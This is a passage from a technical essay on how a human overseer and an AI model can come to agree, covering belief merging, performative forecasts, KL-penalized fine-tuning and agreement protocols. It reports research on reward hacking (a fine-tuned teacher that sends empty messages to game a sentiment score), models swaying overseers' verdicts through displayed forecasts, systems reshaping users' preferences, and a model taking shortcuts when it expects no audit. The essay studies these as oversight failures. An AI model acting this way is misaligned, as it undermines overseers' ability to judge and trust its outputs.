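Kalai and Lehrer proved in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993) that learning can bring such a contest close to equilibrium. Their theorem concerns players who repeat a game forever, see each other's past actions, know their own payoffs and choose the best plan given their beliefs. If the actual course of play is absolutely continuous with respect to each player's beliefs, play eventually comes arbitrarily close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium. This condition holds if each player's prior puts positive probability on the strategies the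 others actually use (a "grain of truth"). The players' forecasts of future play then become nearly correct, and players who respond optimally to such forecasts are nearly in equilibrium.

Beliefs that meet this condition are hard to find. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple case from Kalai and Lehrer's work, the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player considers only strategies of the form "cooperate until round t and then defect, but defect forever as soon as anyone defects". Someone who expects the other player to defect first in round 20 does best by defecting in round 19, which is also a strategy of this form. These strategies therefore include the best responses to beliefs about which of them the other player is using, but they suit only this game. The *grain-of-truth problem*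 is to find a broad class of strategies with the same property.

John Nachbar showed in 1997 and 2005 why it is hard to learn to predict feedback that depends on what the AI does. Suppose the overseer and the AI both use deterministic strategies and learn to predict each other perfectly. The overseer then audits a draft exactly when the AI takes a shortcut on it, and the AI takes a shortcut exactly when the overseer skims the draft. No sequence of actions meets both conditions, so at least one side must be predicting badly or responding badly to its predictions.

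Wyeth and colleagues summarize Nachbar's general result for a broad family of such games. No class of strategies can meet all of these conditions:

- Players learn to predict each other.
- Every player has a nearly best response within the class.
- The class remains the same under simple changes, such as swapping the names of two actions.
- For every randomized strategy, the class includes a deterministic one that always takes an action to which the randomized one gives more than some minimum probability.

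Randomizing doesn't reliably solve the problem, because a player who maximizes expected payoff has a reason to randomize only when two actions are exactly equally good. The overseer is indifferent between auditing and skimming only if the probability of a shortcut is exactly 1/4. They should always audit above that probability and never below it. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 that adding tiny random amounts to the payoffs in games like this one eliminates such ties with probability one. The players then fail to learn to predict each other and do not reach equilibrium.

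Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein found a broad class that works, using an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. A program can query the oracle about whether another program's probability of producing a given output is above p, even if that program also queries the oracle. The oracle returns yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, and may return a random answer if it is exactly p.

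Allowing the oracle to answer randomly when the probability is exactly 1/2 prevents a paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will approve a draft with probability above 1/2, then approves the draft only if the answer is no. A definite answer would always be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program approves half the time, so its probability of approval is exactly 1/2 and the random answer is allowed.

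Programs with this oracle can compute every ordinary computable strategy, a mixture that dominates all the strategies such programs can compute, and a best response to that mixture. Players who use the mixture as their prior therefore give positive weight to each other's actual strategies.

The 2016 solution used players who follow Thompson sampling. Each player picks a hypothesis at random, with probability given by its current weight, acts optimally for that hypothesis for a while, and then picks again. The players thus experiment enough to approach equilibrium even in an unknown game. Wyeth and colleagues completed the solution for Kalai and Lehrer's original setting, where players simply maximize expected payoff in a known repeated game.

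Nachbar's result does not apply to their class because the class contains randomized strategies that no deterministic strategy in it can imitate in the way the result requires. Foster and Young's result does not apply because the class excludes arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs, and because the oracle can adjust the players' beliefs so that two actions have exactly equal value.

This proves that mutual learning is logically possible, but gives little reason to expect it between a person and a neural network. All players must use the same oracle, an assumption that Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify. Programs can approximate some reflective oracles ever more closely, but they give no measure of how close they are at any point.

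Equilibrium may also be a poor outcome. Leike notes that Thompson samplers in a repeated prisoner's dilemma may not end up cooperating, because constant defection is also an equilibrium. If both players in the simple version above defect in the first round, neither learns how long the other would have cooperated. They agree about everything that will happen but may still disagree about what would have happened otherwise, like the overseer and the model who never see a compensation draft.

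A company can avoid much of the circularity by deciding in advance how the overseer will behave. If the overseer audits a random 30% of drafts regardless of the AI's record, the model has only one number to learn about audits. But the overseer then can't audit more when the AI becomes less reliable.

### Forecasts that change the verdicts

An AI's outputs can also change what the overseer approves. Research on *performative prediction* deals with forecasts that affect the outcomes they predict. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a route that is forecast to be the fastest but becomes congested because so many drivers follow the forecast.

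Suppose the company displays the model's forecast next to each draft. Without the display, the overseer would approve half of the drafts. When the display shows a forecast p, they approve with probability 0.05 + 0.9p.

| Displayed forecast | Actual approval rate | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

*Performative Prediction* (2020) distinguishes two standards of success for such forecasts. A forecast is *performatively stable* if no other forecast fits the resulting data better. It is *performatively optimal* if its error on the data it produces is smaller than any other forecast's error would be on the data that forecast would produce. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) describes stability as predicting well in hindsight, while optimality depends on what would have happened under other forecasts.

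In the table, only 0.5 is stable. It matches the approval rate exactly but has the largest error of any forecast, because it leaves each verdict as uncertain as possible. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives other examples in which methods for finding stable forecasts lead to the worst possible error. The optimal forecasts here are 0 and 1, because they push the overseer towards always rejecting or always approving, which makes the overseer more predictable.

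If the company always displays 1, the overseer will eventually notice that they approve 95% of drafts and come to expect it. H and T are then both 0.95, and M is within 0.05 of them. The model now agrees with the overseer and predicts their judgments well, but only because displaying 1 raised an approval rate that would otherwise have been 0.5.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that algorithms can efficiently find forecasts that are calibrated on average, however the forecasts affect the outcomes. The calibration error shrinks like 1/√n with n observations. Suppose a contrarian overseer rejects every draft with a displayed forecast above 0.5 and approves the rest. If a model switches at random between 0.499 and 0.501, half the drafts will be approved, so its forecasts will pass any calibration test that treats such close values alike.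 But they don't help identify which drafts are good. Perdomo shows that calibrated forecasts can explain none of the variation in outcomes and have the largest possible prediction error.

*Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) describes a tension between forecasting outcomes and steering people towards good ones. It constructs a single predictor that decision-makers with different objectives can each use to find their best decision. This helps once the company has chosen an objective, but if that objective is to maximize approvals, the company would still have reason to display 1.

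### Whose preferences count

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study AI systems that can change what people want. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially values this at −100, but once he has become a conspiracy theorist, he values it at 100. A system that maximizes the sum of his satisfaction, as he feels it at each step, will convert him whenever the interaction lasts more than two steps. Over ten steps, the total is −100 + 9 × 100 = 800.

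Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences would prevent this if he started out opposed to conspiracy theories. But if he already believed in them, the system would keep showing them to him and would not be rewarded for helping him reconsider. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to define success when preferences can change, and find that each either encourages undesirable influence or is so cautious that the system may do nothing in many situations.

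The display example makes it possible to compare several definitions directly.

| Definition of success | Forecast the model displays | Does it exclude changing the overseer? |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast fits the verdicts that follow it | 0.5 | No |
| The forecast error is as small as possible | 0 or 1 | No, it rewards it |
| The overseer approves as many drafts as possible | 1 | No, it rewards it |
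| The forecast fits the verdicts the overseer would give without the display | 0.5 | Yes, for influence through the display |

Under the first definition, this overseer's approval rate ends up at 0.5 only because of how they happen to respond to the displayed forecast. If they followed it completely, every forecast from 0 to 1 would come true and count as a success.

Merging with H doesn't rule out influence on the overseer either, even if H is the distribution that the overseer held at the start. An overseer who knows that confident forecasts sway them can predict their own 95% approval rate from the beginning. The model can then merge with H as the Blackwell–Dubins theorem describes, even though the forecasts it displays cause a change that the overseer predicted but may not want.

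A company can also test the fourth definition by hiding the forecast on a random tenth of drafts. If the overseer approved 50% of those drafts and 95% of the rest, the forecast's influence would quickly be clear. The test would miss lasting changes in the overseer's judgment, because the same overseer judges both groups. To detect those, the company would need verdicts on the same drafts from people who haven't worked with the system.

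A difference between the two groups of people would still not show that the AI's influence was bad. The overseer might have learned from the AI's drafts that a standard phrase misstates the refund rules, and might now rightly reject drafts that contain it. Approval rates alone can't distinguish this from manipulation, so someone has to examine why the overseer's judgments changed.

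## Predicting a generative model from its training data

So far, M has predicted verdicts. A language model also predicts text, and it writes by drawing each token (a word or part of a word) from its own predictions. Johnston's answer to the misjudgment problem relies on this, because a person who can predict the texts a model learned from should be able to predict the texts it writes. In this argument, H, M and T are distributions over a sequence of texts, and T is the distribution that human writers' texts follow.

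Suppose the company trains a model on its employees' old replies. The overseer has read such replies for years and expects 30% of new ones to offer a refund and 0.5% to blame the customer. If M is close to H, the model will do each at about the expected rate, and the overseer can forecast this without knowing how the model works. *When can a mimic surprise you?* calls this match *synchronisation*.

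### What the argument assumes

Johnston's argument needs four things to be true:

- The model learns roughly as a Bayesian would.
- It writes by sampling from its predictions.
- Its prior is compatible with the overseer's.
- The model and the overseer learn from the same data.

Training penalizes a language model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each actual next token. Forecasts equal to T's minimize that penalty on average, so with enough data M tends towards T, even though language models don't apply Bayes' rule. The overseer can then predict the model only if H is also close to T.

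The sampling condition holds if a developer draws text from the model as it stands, but not if the developer always takes the most probable token or trains the model further. Small errors can also compound as the model writes. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* that ordinary training never teaches a model to handle these errors, because the model learns from human text but then has to continue its own.

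Nobody can check directly whether the priors are compatible, so Johnston relies on a comparison between an untrained network and an infant's brain. The two priors can assign different probabilities to a text, as long as the same texts are possible under both. Johnston also accepts that a person's predictions and a model's do not merge exactly, since language models are much better than people at predicting the next word.

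The data differ too, because a model reads far more than any person can. Johnston mentions experiments in which models trained on nonsense text still did well on later tasks. This is weak evidence that pretrained models are useful for some reason other than agreement with people. Johnston gave a 45% chance to the central claim that developers can fine-tune a model so that it roughly matches a person's expectations.

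### Agreement on features

Johnston later proposed that, instead of predicting whole replies, the overseer track only a few features, such as whether a statement seems true to them and whether it is true. These two features have four combinations, and a suitable prior is easy to write down. For example, the overseer can start with a count of one for each combination and forecast a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 4) for a combination that occurred k times in n statements. This prior has full support, meaning it gives positive probability to every region of possible frequencies. The overseer still has to find out which statements are true, perhaps by checking a sample.

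The model's prior may be too narrow. Suppose 99.9% of the statements in the archive are true, but no setting of the model's parameters makes more than 95% of its own statements true. An overseer who relied on the archive would expect 99.9% of the model's statements to be true, when at most 95% would be. Johnston thinks something like this happens when language models make up facts.

The overseer's forecasts can also differ from the model's because the model conditions on whole texts, while the overseer records only features of them. Under the usual compatibility condition, the overseer's forecast merges with M's forecast from the features alone, which may differ from the one the model uses when it writes. Suppose a random half of the replies mention a sale, and a reply offers compensation with probability 0.9 if the previous reply mentioned a sale and 0.1 otherwise. An overseer who records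 only offers of compensation sees what looks like a series of fair coin tosses and always forecasts 0.5. The model's forecast is always 0.9 or 0.1, so the gap stays at 0.4.

Johnston addresses this by assuming that the texts are *exchangeable* under M, meaning that M gives the same texts the same probability in any order. The texts then affect the forecast of a feature only through the evidence they give about its long-run frequency. As the record grows, M's forecast from the full texts and its forecast from the features both approach that frequency. Exchangeability is a reasonable assumption for unrelated documents in random order, but not for successive messages in a conversation.

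Johnston also warns that features tied to performance and features tied to safety may converge at different speeds. Suppose 90% of replies are polite and one in 10,000 makes a promise the company cannot legally keep. To estimate each frequency with a standard error of 10% of its value, the overseer needs about 11 replies for politeness and about a million for such promises. The overseer could therefore predict the model's ordinary work accurately long before knowing much about its dangerous mistakes.

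If only labelled features mattered, a developer could fit a statistical model to them and ignore the overseer's intuitions. Johnston cares about those intuitions because people leave many things unsaid. For example, an overseer may never think to penalize replies that cause psychological harm, because such replies hardly ever occur in the texts they know. Leaving out this penalty is safe only if such replies are just as rare in the model's output.

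*When can a mimic surprise you?* proposes a test of the theory. Volunteers label features in human texts and in the model's texts. A researcher trains one classifier on the human texts and another on some of the model's texts, then tests both on the rest of the model's texts. As language models improve, the difference in accuracy between the classifiers should shrink.

A shrinking gap would show that the same wording signals the same features in both kinds of text, but not that the features are equally common. A model that offered a refund in every reply might produce no gap, because a classifier trained on human replies would recognize every offer. The test would be more informative if researchers also compared how often each feature occurs. Jelassi and colleagues build a similar comparison into training by matching feature statistics of the model's own output to those of human text. They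 report that this method matches the accuracy of training with automatically checked rewards, which harms calibration, and that it also improves the quality of the model's output distribution.

### Fine-tuning as conditioning

Developers rarely use a model exactly as it comes out of this training. They usually fine-tune it, often with RLHF. If r(x) is the reward for text x and M′ is the fine-tuned model, a standard recipe maximizes

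average reward − β × KL(M′, M).

KL(M′, M) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the average of ln(M′(x)/M(x)) over the texts x that M′ generates. The number β sets how heavily the developer penalizes departures from M.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains that the best model this recipe can produce is a posterior, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The posterior is M*(x) = M(x)e^(r(x)/β)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Written in terms of M*, the objective is β ln Z − β × KL(M′, M*), which is largest when M′ equals M*. If the reward is 0 for acceptable texts and minus infinity for the rest, M* is exactly M conditioned on the text being acceptable, which is the distribution a developer would get by sampling from M and discarding every unacceptable text.

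Suppose 60% of the original model's statements are true, and the overseer misjudges 1% of true statements and 1% of false ones. The developer gives a reward of 1 to statements that seem true and 0 to the others.

| Statement | Original model | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seems true and is true | 59.4% | 79.6% | 99.3% |
| Seems true but is false | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Seems false but is true | 0.6% | 0.3% | almost 0 |
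| Seems false and is false | 39.6% | 19.5% | almost 0 |

In every column, 99.3% of the statements that seem true are true. The overseer can learn this figure from human texts and apply it to the fine-tuned model. Without the penalty, every statement that seems true would be equally good, so the model might repeat a single trivial statement or a convincing falsehood. Korbak, Perez and Buckley call this *distribution collapse* and note that it can happen even if the reward captures people's preferences perfectly.

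Conditioning also magnifies any disagreement between the overseer and the model, especially when the rewarded feature is rare. If H and M are within total variation distance δ, and either gives the feature probability z, the conditioned distributions can differ by up to δ/z. When δ = 0.001, this limit is 0.0017 for a feature that 60% of texts have, but 1 for a feature that one text in 1,000 has. In the second case, the overseer may be completely wrong about what the fine-tuned model will write.

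### When success depends on the reader

In the truth example, the reward depends only on the text and the overseer's reading of it. But developers often want an effect on the world, which the text only partly controls. In Johnston's example, a model writes a book and earns a reward of 0 if a random reader accepts the book's thesis, and minus infinity otherwise. Any book that a reader might reject has an expected reward of minus infinity. Only books that convince every reader avoid this, and Johnston calls them the *forcing set*.

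Suppose one book in 100,000 argues that the sky is blue and persuades everyone, while each of the others persuades 1% of readers. Only 0.1% of the human-written books that persuaded someone are about the sky, so the overseer expects persuasive books on many subjects. But the fine-tuned model writes only about the sky. The distance between the overseer's forecast and the model's output is 0.999, the share of past successes that came from outside the forcing set (here, the books about the sky). Johnston suggests estimating the share that came from inside the set to measure how prone an objective is to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it.

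A milder reward, of 1 for success and 0 for failure, gives the following results.

| β | Books about the sky | Readers persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.001% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.003% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 17% | 17% |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With β = 0.1, about 95% of successes come from books about the sky, compared with the 0.1% that the overseer expects.

The developer could make the overseer's forecast correct by using the logarithm of a book's chance of success as the reward, with β = 1. The model's books would then follow exactly the distribution of past successes, but they would persuade only 1.1% of new readers, because most past successes were luck. In this example, the developer has to choose between a model that the overseer can predict and one that persuades people.

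Johnston adds that a feature may accompany a good outcome without causing it. For example, employees might write longer replies to friendly customers, who are also easier to satisfy. A model that learned to write longer replies would then not satisfy any more customers.

### Experiments with compilable code

Whether a program compiles depends only on its text, so the conditioning argument should apply. In *Energy-Based Models for Code Generation under Compilability Constraints*, Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2021) trained a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters on Python functions from a collection of 713,000. The model then wrote functions of its own, and 56% of them compiled.

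They tried three ways to raise the share of generated functions that compile. Rewarding every compilable function equally raised the rate quickly but shrank most of the functions to a single line. Rewarding each compilable function in proportion to its original probability led the model to write one short function over and over. The most successful method trained the model to match its original distribution conditioned on compiling, which raised the rate, kept the variety and made the functions only slightly shorter.

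Perfect conditioning would also shorten the average function, because short functions have fewer places for errors. So this slight shortening isn't necessarily a sign of lost agreement, a possibility Johnston raised. Johnston also describes this method as fine-tuning with a KL penalty, though it doesn't use the reward-and-penalty recipe.

Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2021) tested that recipe in *Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting*, along with a version of their own method for models that respond to a prompt. One task was to translate from English to French, writing "2" instead of the French word for "two". Another was to complete a Python function from its name and arguments.

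| Training | Numbers as digits | Compilable functions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% of translations | About 40% |
| Towards the conditioned distribution | 70%, with almost no loss of quality | About 65%, with normal length and complexity |
| Reward with a KL penalty | No improvement | Simple, highly repetitive code |
| Reward alone | Improvement by adding all the digits at the end | Shorter functions |

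*On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022) found similar problems across six other tasks. The penalty limited how far the model moved from the original, but its outputs still became less varied and its training was very unstable. These models are tiny by current standards, so the exact rates matter little today. The results still show that training can miss the conditioned distribution even when it is the best solution in theory.

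### Staying close to an imitator

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that reaching that solution may not be safe either. The penalty keeps the fine-tuned model close to M, which is only an imitation of the people the developer trusts.

Suppose employees never insult customers. The original model's training data can't rule out insults, so the model assigns an insult probability 1/1,000 in an unfamiliar kind of case. A fine-tuned model that always insults customers in such cases has a divergence of only ln 1,000, or 6.9, from the original model, but an infinite divergence from the employees. Learning from human data ensures that the imitator gives some probability to what people do. It doesn't ensure that the imitator gives zero probability to what people would never do, which safety requires. The compatibility conditions for merging are one-sided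 in the same way.

Cohen and colleagues prove a general version for an imitator that uses Solomonoff's prior. Any hypothesis about how people behave can be amended with the clause "but after event E, do whatever earns a near-maximal reward". If E has never happened, the amended hypothesis fits the data exactly as well as the original, and its prior weight is lower only because the clause makes its program longer. If the clause takes 20 extra bits, the imitator gives a switch to reward-seeking after E a probability of at least about one in a million. The fine-tuned model can then pursue reward without restraint after E, while its total divergence from the imitator over its whole lifetime is at most 13.9 nats.

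More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened. Cohen and colleagues show that the complexity of the simplest such event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. This is compatible with the merging theorems, which would let the weight of such hypotheses eventually shrink to zero but don't limit how long this takes.

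A limit on total variation distance, the measure in those theorems, would be even worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, the only actions that gain probability are those that maximize reward, even if the imitator is perfect. With a limit of 0.01, for example, the fine-tuned model could take a disastrous but highly rewarded action almost 1% of the time. A KL penalty does prevent the model from taking actions to which the imitator assigns zero probability.

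Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with the language model Mixtral. A fine-tuned version played a teacher in a written conversation, and the original model played the student. The reward was higher when the student's replies sounded more positive. They capped the total divergence from the original model at 10 or 20 for each conversation.

The teacher learned to send empty messages, and the student then tended to do the same. The scoring program counted an empty reply as neutral, which gave it half the maximum score. Most of the divergence came from the first few empty messages, because after those the original model also predicted empty messages. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the original teacher over the fine-tuned one in 85% of cases with a cap of 10 and 89% with a cap of 20.

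A divergence of 10 corresponds to conditioning on an event that happens in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that human teachers respond with repeated silence even that often. If they are right, the fine-tuned model stayed within a divergence of 10 from the imitator but not from the human teachers.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence is a simple behaviour, but the theorem concerns behaviour that is simple because it maximizes reward. The teacher only partly controls the student's mood, so given Johnston's argument about persuasion, we would expect trouble here too.

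Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the imitator with the cautious one described earlier, which asks for help when its leading hypotheses disagree. As long as the true hypothesis is among them, this imitator never gives an action more probability than the trusted people would, so any model within a given divergence of the imitator is also within that divergence of the people. Cohen and colleagues could not test this proposal because nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. They object to maximizing reward on top of an imitator, but not to imitation itself. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that advanced imitators on their own would probably not cause human extinction.

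In an online discussion of the work by Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, one commenter questioned whether imitation is any more limited than reward, since someone who can extend past rewards to a new situation can probably also extend normal behaviour to it. Someone replied that rewards extend further, because people might be glad of a cure for malaria even if it involved steps no person would have taken. In another comment, someone suggested applying the penalty to summaries of the text as well as to its tokens, which resembles Johnston's use of features. For example, "The teacher never speaks" would be an odd summary of a lesson even if each further silence was easy to predict. The commenter acknowledged that someone would have to test whether the original model gives such summaries a low probability.

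Other critics would rather fix the reward. A commenter on *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, an online version of Korbak, Perez and Buckley's argument, called staying close to the original distribution "more of a hack" than capturing what people care about. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes a similar case and notes that some recent large-scale training has worked without an explicit KL penalty. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), the penalty improved results with an ordinary reward model but worsened them with one trained to give cautious scores.

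These methods may well produce better texts, but without the penalty, the fine-tuned model no longer approximates the original model conditioned on a reward. An overseer who knows only the human texts then has no rule for predicting what the fine-tuned model will write, and has to study its output.

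## Reaching agreement by exchanging predictions

So far, the overseer's feedback has been a verdict on each draft. The overseer and the model could instead take turns stating their predictions about the same draft, starting with the overseer, until the predictions match. Unlike merging, which relies on a long record that both sides see, this method uses information that only one side has. For example, the model may have the full order history, while the overseer may have spoken to the customer.

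### Why honest forecasts can't stay apart

By Aumann's theorem, two forecasters with the same prior must give an event the same probability once their forecasts are common knowledge. Suppose both forecasts are common knowledge and the model's is 0.7. Then both sides know that the actual situation lies in a certain set, both know that the other knows this, and so on, and the model forecasts 0.7 in every situation in the set. The set is made up of whole groups of situations, and the model cannot tell apart the situations within a group. The event has probability 0.7 within each group, so it has probability 0.7 within the whole set. The same reasoning shows that the overseer's forecast equals the event's probability within the set, which is also 0.7 because the two sides share a prior.

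An example adapted from Aumann shows that two sides can know each other's forecasts without those forecasts being common knowledge. Suppose a complaint is one of four equally likely kinds, and a draft suits only kinds 1 and 4. The model learns from the order history whether the complaint is kind 1 or 2, or instead kind 3 or 4. The overseer learns from a phone call only whether it is kind 4. Each side knows what the other could have learned, and the complaint is actually kind 1.

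| Round | Speaker | Forecast that the draft is suitable | What the listener learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model | 1/2 | Nothing, because the model would forecast 1/2 in either case |
| 2 | Overseer | 1/3 | The complaint is not of kind 4 |
| 3 | Model | 1/2 | The complaint is of kind 1 or 2, because otherwise the model would now forecast 0 |
| 4 | Overseer | 1/2 | Nothing new, and the forecasts match |

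Each side could have worked out the other's first forecast in advance, but the two forecasts still differed. The overseer's forecast was not common knowledge, because the overseer could not rule out a complaint of kind 3. If the complaint had been of kind 3, the model could not have ruled out kind 4, for which the overseer would forecast 1. The model resolved the disagreement by repeating its first forecast after hearing the overseer's.

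John Geanakoplos and Heracles Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that such a conversation always ends in agreement if the number of possible situations is finite. As long as the two sides disagree, some later message will let a listener rule out a situation, and this can happen only finitely many times. But reaching agreement could take a very long time if there are many situations.

Scott Aaronson removed this dependence in 2005 by requiring only approximate agreement. He showed that the two forecasts come within ε of each other with probability 1 − δ after on the order of 1/(ε²δ) messages, however many situations there are (Collina, Goel and colleagues, *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, 2024). Both sides still need the same correct prior and must compute exact posteriors from it. The number of steps in Aaronson's procedure for approximating those posteriors grows faster than exponentially in 1/ε.

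### A conversation without a common prior

Collina and colleagues replace the common prior with a condition that each side can meet by learning from past errors. Like Vovk's betting theorem, their result needs no prior at all, but the forecasts concern a single outcome instead of the infinite future. The protocol deals with one case a day, which here is one draft:

1. The model and the overseer each see some facts about the draft, and these may be different facts.
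2. The model announces a forecast of the outcome, such as 0.5 for "this draft is suitable".
3. The overseer replies with a forecast.
4. They continue to take turns, with the model speaking in odd rounds and the overseer in even ones. Each forecast can use everything the speaker has seen so far, including earlier days.
5. The conversation ends as soon as a forecast is within ε of the one just before it.
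6. Both sides learn the outcome, and the next day begins.

*Conversation calibration* replaces the assumption of a common prior. A side is conversation-calibrated if, for every k, v and v′, the outcomes average v over the days on which it forecast v in round k after the other side forecast v′ in the round before. Exact forecasts rarely recur, so the working definition sorts the other side's forecasts into narrow bands and allows an error that becomes negligible as the days accumulate.

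A Bayesian with a correct prior would be right on average given the whole conversation. Conversation calibration requires this only given the last two forecasts, so there are far fewer combinations to get right.

Under this condition, every further round of disagreement improves accuracy. Suppose that on 100 days the model opens with 0.5 and the overseer replies with 0.8. If the overseer is calibrated, 80 of those drafts are suitable. The forecast 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 each day, or 25 in total, while the forecast 0.8 has a total squared error of 80 × 0.04 + 20 × 0.64 = 16. The difference of 9 equals 100 × 0.3². In general, replacing a forecast v′ with a calibrated reply v reduces squared error by (v − v′)² per day on average. The conversation continues only if the gap is at least ε, so each round that ends in disagreement reduces squared error by at least ε² on average.

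If the two sides still disagree by more than ε on more than a share δ of days after some round, that round has lowered the average squared error over all days by at least ε²δ. The average starts no higher than 1 and cannot fall below 0, so there can be at most 1/(ε²δ) such rounds. The two sides therefore agree within ε on all but a share δ of days after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds, which is 1,000 rounds when ε and δ are both 0.1.

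Typical conversations must be much shorter than 1,000 forecasts, which is more than any overseer would exchange about one draft. Each round of disagreement reduces that day's squared error by at least 0.01, and the total reduction averages at most 1 per day, so the average conversation has at most about 100 rounds. If the model's opening forecasts already have an average squared error of 0.1, the average is at most about a dozen rounds.

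Bayesians who share a correct prior are automatically conversation-calibrated, so the theorem also recovers Aaronson's bound, up to a constant factor. A developer can make any other model conversation-calibrated by having it run a separate routine for each round and each band of the overseer's last forecast. Each routine adjusts the model's forecasts to past outcomes from the same round and band. This works even if an adversary picks the outcomes, and it leaves the model's opening forecast unchanged. In this simplest version, the later forecasts depend only on the overseer's last forecast, the round and past outcomes, so the model makes no further use of what it knows about the draft after its opening forecast.

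### When the overseer only names an action

Stating one probability after another is tedious, and many people find it hard. In another version of the protocol, the overseer and the model exchange only their preferred actions, such as sending the draft, revising it or passing the complaint to a manager. They agree when, by each side's estimate, the other's choice is at most ε worse than its own, on a scale of value from 0 to 1.

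Calibration now means that each side's underlying forecasts are right on average for every pair of latest suggestions (nine pairs if there are three actions). If the overseer rejects the model's suggestion because another action seems at least ε better, that action is at least ε better on average. Each round of disagreement therefore gains ε per day instead of ε². This lowers the limit to about 1/(εδ) rounds, or 100 when ε and δ are both 0.1. The limit doesn't depend on how many possible outcomes the forecasts cover.

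This version assumes that the model already has the value the overseer places on each action under each outcome. A designer who wants to learn the overseer's values would still have much of the problem to solve.

Naming only actions can also hide information that would change the decision. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, give an example with three hidden facts, b₁, b₂ and b₃, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. In the complaints case, the model would know the first and third, and the overseer the second. The probability that the draft is suitable is

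0.5 + 0.20b₁ + 0.15b₁b₂ + 0.10b₁b₂b₃.

Suppose the facts are +1, −1 and +1. If the two sides exchange probabilities, the model outputs 0.70, the overseer answers 0.55, and the model then outputs 0.45, which is correct and favours rejection. If they exchange only "approve" or "reject", the model outputs "approve" and the overseer, whose probability is 0.55, also answers "approve", so they agree at once on the wrong action. The overseer's answer gives the model no information about b₂, because the overseer would have approved either way. In this example, exchanging actions leads to the wrong choice a quarter of the time.

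### What the overseer has to supply

The theorem replaces the assumption of a shared prior with three practical requirements: both sides must learn the outcome after each conversation, they must have many conversations, and the overseer must be calibrated too.

The required number of conversations may be the hardest condition to meet. If both sides use the routines described above, Collina and colleagues' result requires on the order of 1/(ε⁶δ³) conversations, which is a billion when ε and δ are 0.1. If the conversation about each draft took only a minute, this would take about two million eight-hour working days. For the version with actions, their formula gives around 20 million conversations for three actions and a yes-or-no outcome, ignoring constants. These figures allow for outcomes chosen by an adversary. A designer willing to assume that the cases come from a stable distribution can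 calibrate the model on far fewer.

Calibration is also a strong requirement for the overseer. Events the overseer forecasts at 0.8 must happen 80% of the time whether the model has just predicted 0.3 or 0.6, and in the tenth round as well as the second. If only the model is calibrated, its rounds still lower the error, but the overseer's rounds can raise it again, so there is no limit on the length of the conversation.

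People may well fail this requirement by deferring to the model. Suppose the model predicts 0.5 and the overseer's information supports 0.9, but the overseer politely says 0.7. If the overseer always goes halfway like this, the model can learn from past outcomes that a reply of 0.7 to 0.5 means 0.9, and correct for it. Shi and colleagues prove for a general version of their example that such a correction recovers the original belief, provided that different beliefs still lead to different reports. If the overseer just repeats the model's forecast, the model cannot recover the overseer's belief this way, and the conversation ends in immediate agreement.

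### When the outcome is a judgment

The protocol also needs an outcome to check predictions against. In the motivating example of Collina and colleagues, a doctor consults a predictive model, and the outcome could be the patient's later condition. For drafts, it could be the result of a fact check, and the protocol would then be aimed at correctness. But a designer who wants the model to match the overseer needs to use the overseer's own considered judgment as the outcome. H then describes what the overseer expects to conclude after careful thought, M describes what the model expects the overseer to conclude, and T is the law that those conclusions follow.

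Such an exchange could help because neither side has all the relevant information. After a first reading, the overseer might give a 0.9 probability of approving a draft. The model might predict 0.4, because the overseer has rejected most similar drafts after looking up the refund rules. But the overseer might know that the rules changed yesterday.

The simplest outcome to predict is the overseer's verdict at the end of the conversation. It is always available, but the conversation may have changed it, as displayed forecasts changed the verdict in the earlier example. Both sides' predictions could then be calibrated and have low error only because the overseer had adopted the model's opinion.

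The overseer's verdict comes closer to a considered judgment if they reach it later, after checking the facts and without looking at the forecasts. This doubles the work, and the overseer may still remember the conversation. A colleague who never saw the forecasts could judge the draft instead, but the verdict would then be the colleague's rather than the overseer's.

Considered judgments can also be inconsistent. If the overseer would approve a draft with probability p on each careful reading, two independent readings differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and the best possible forecast has an expected squared error of p(1 − p). The expected squared error therefore cannot fall below half the rate at which the overseer's careful verdicts reverse. If 20% would reverse on another reading, the minimum is 0.1. A company could estimate this minimum by having the overseer carefully reread a sample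 of drafts.

### Agreement that leaves knowledge unshared

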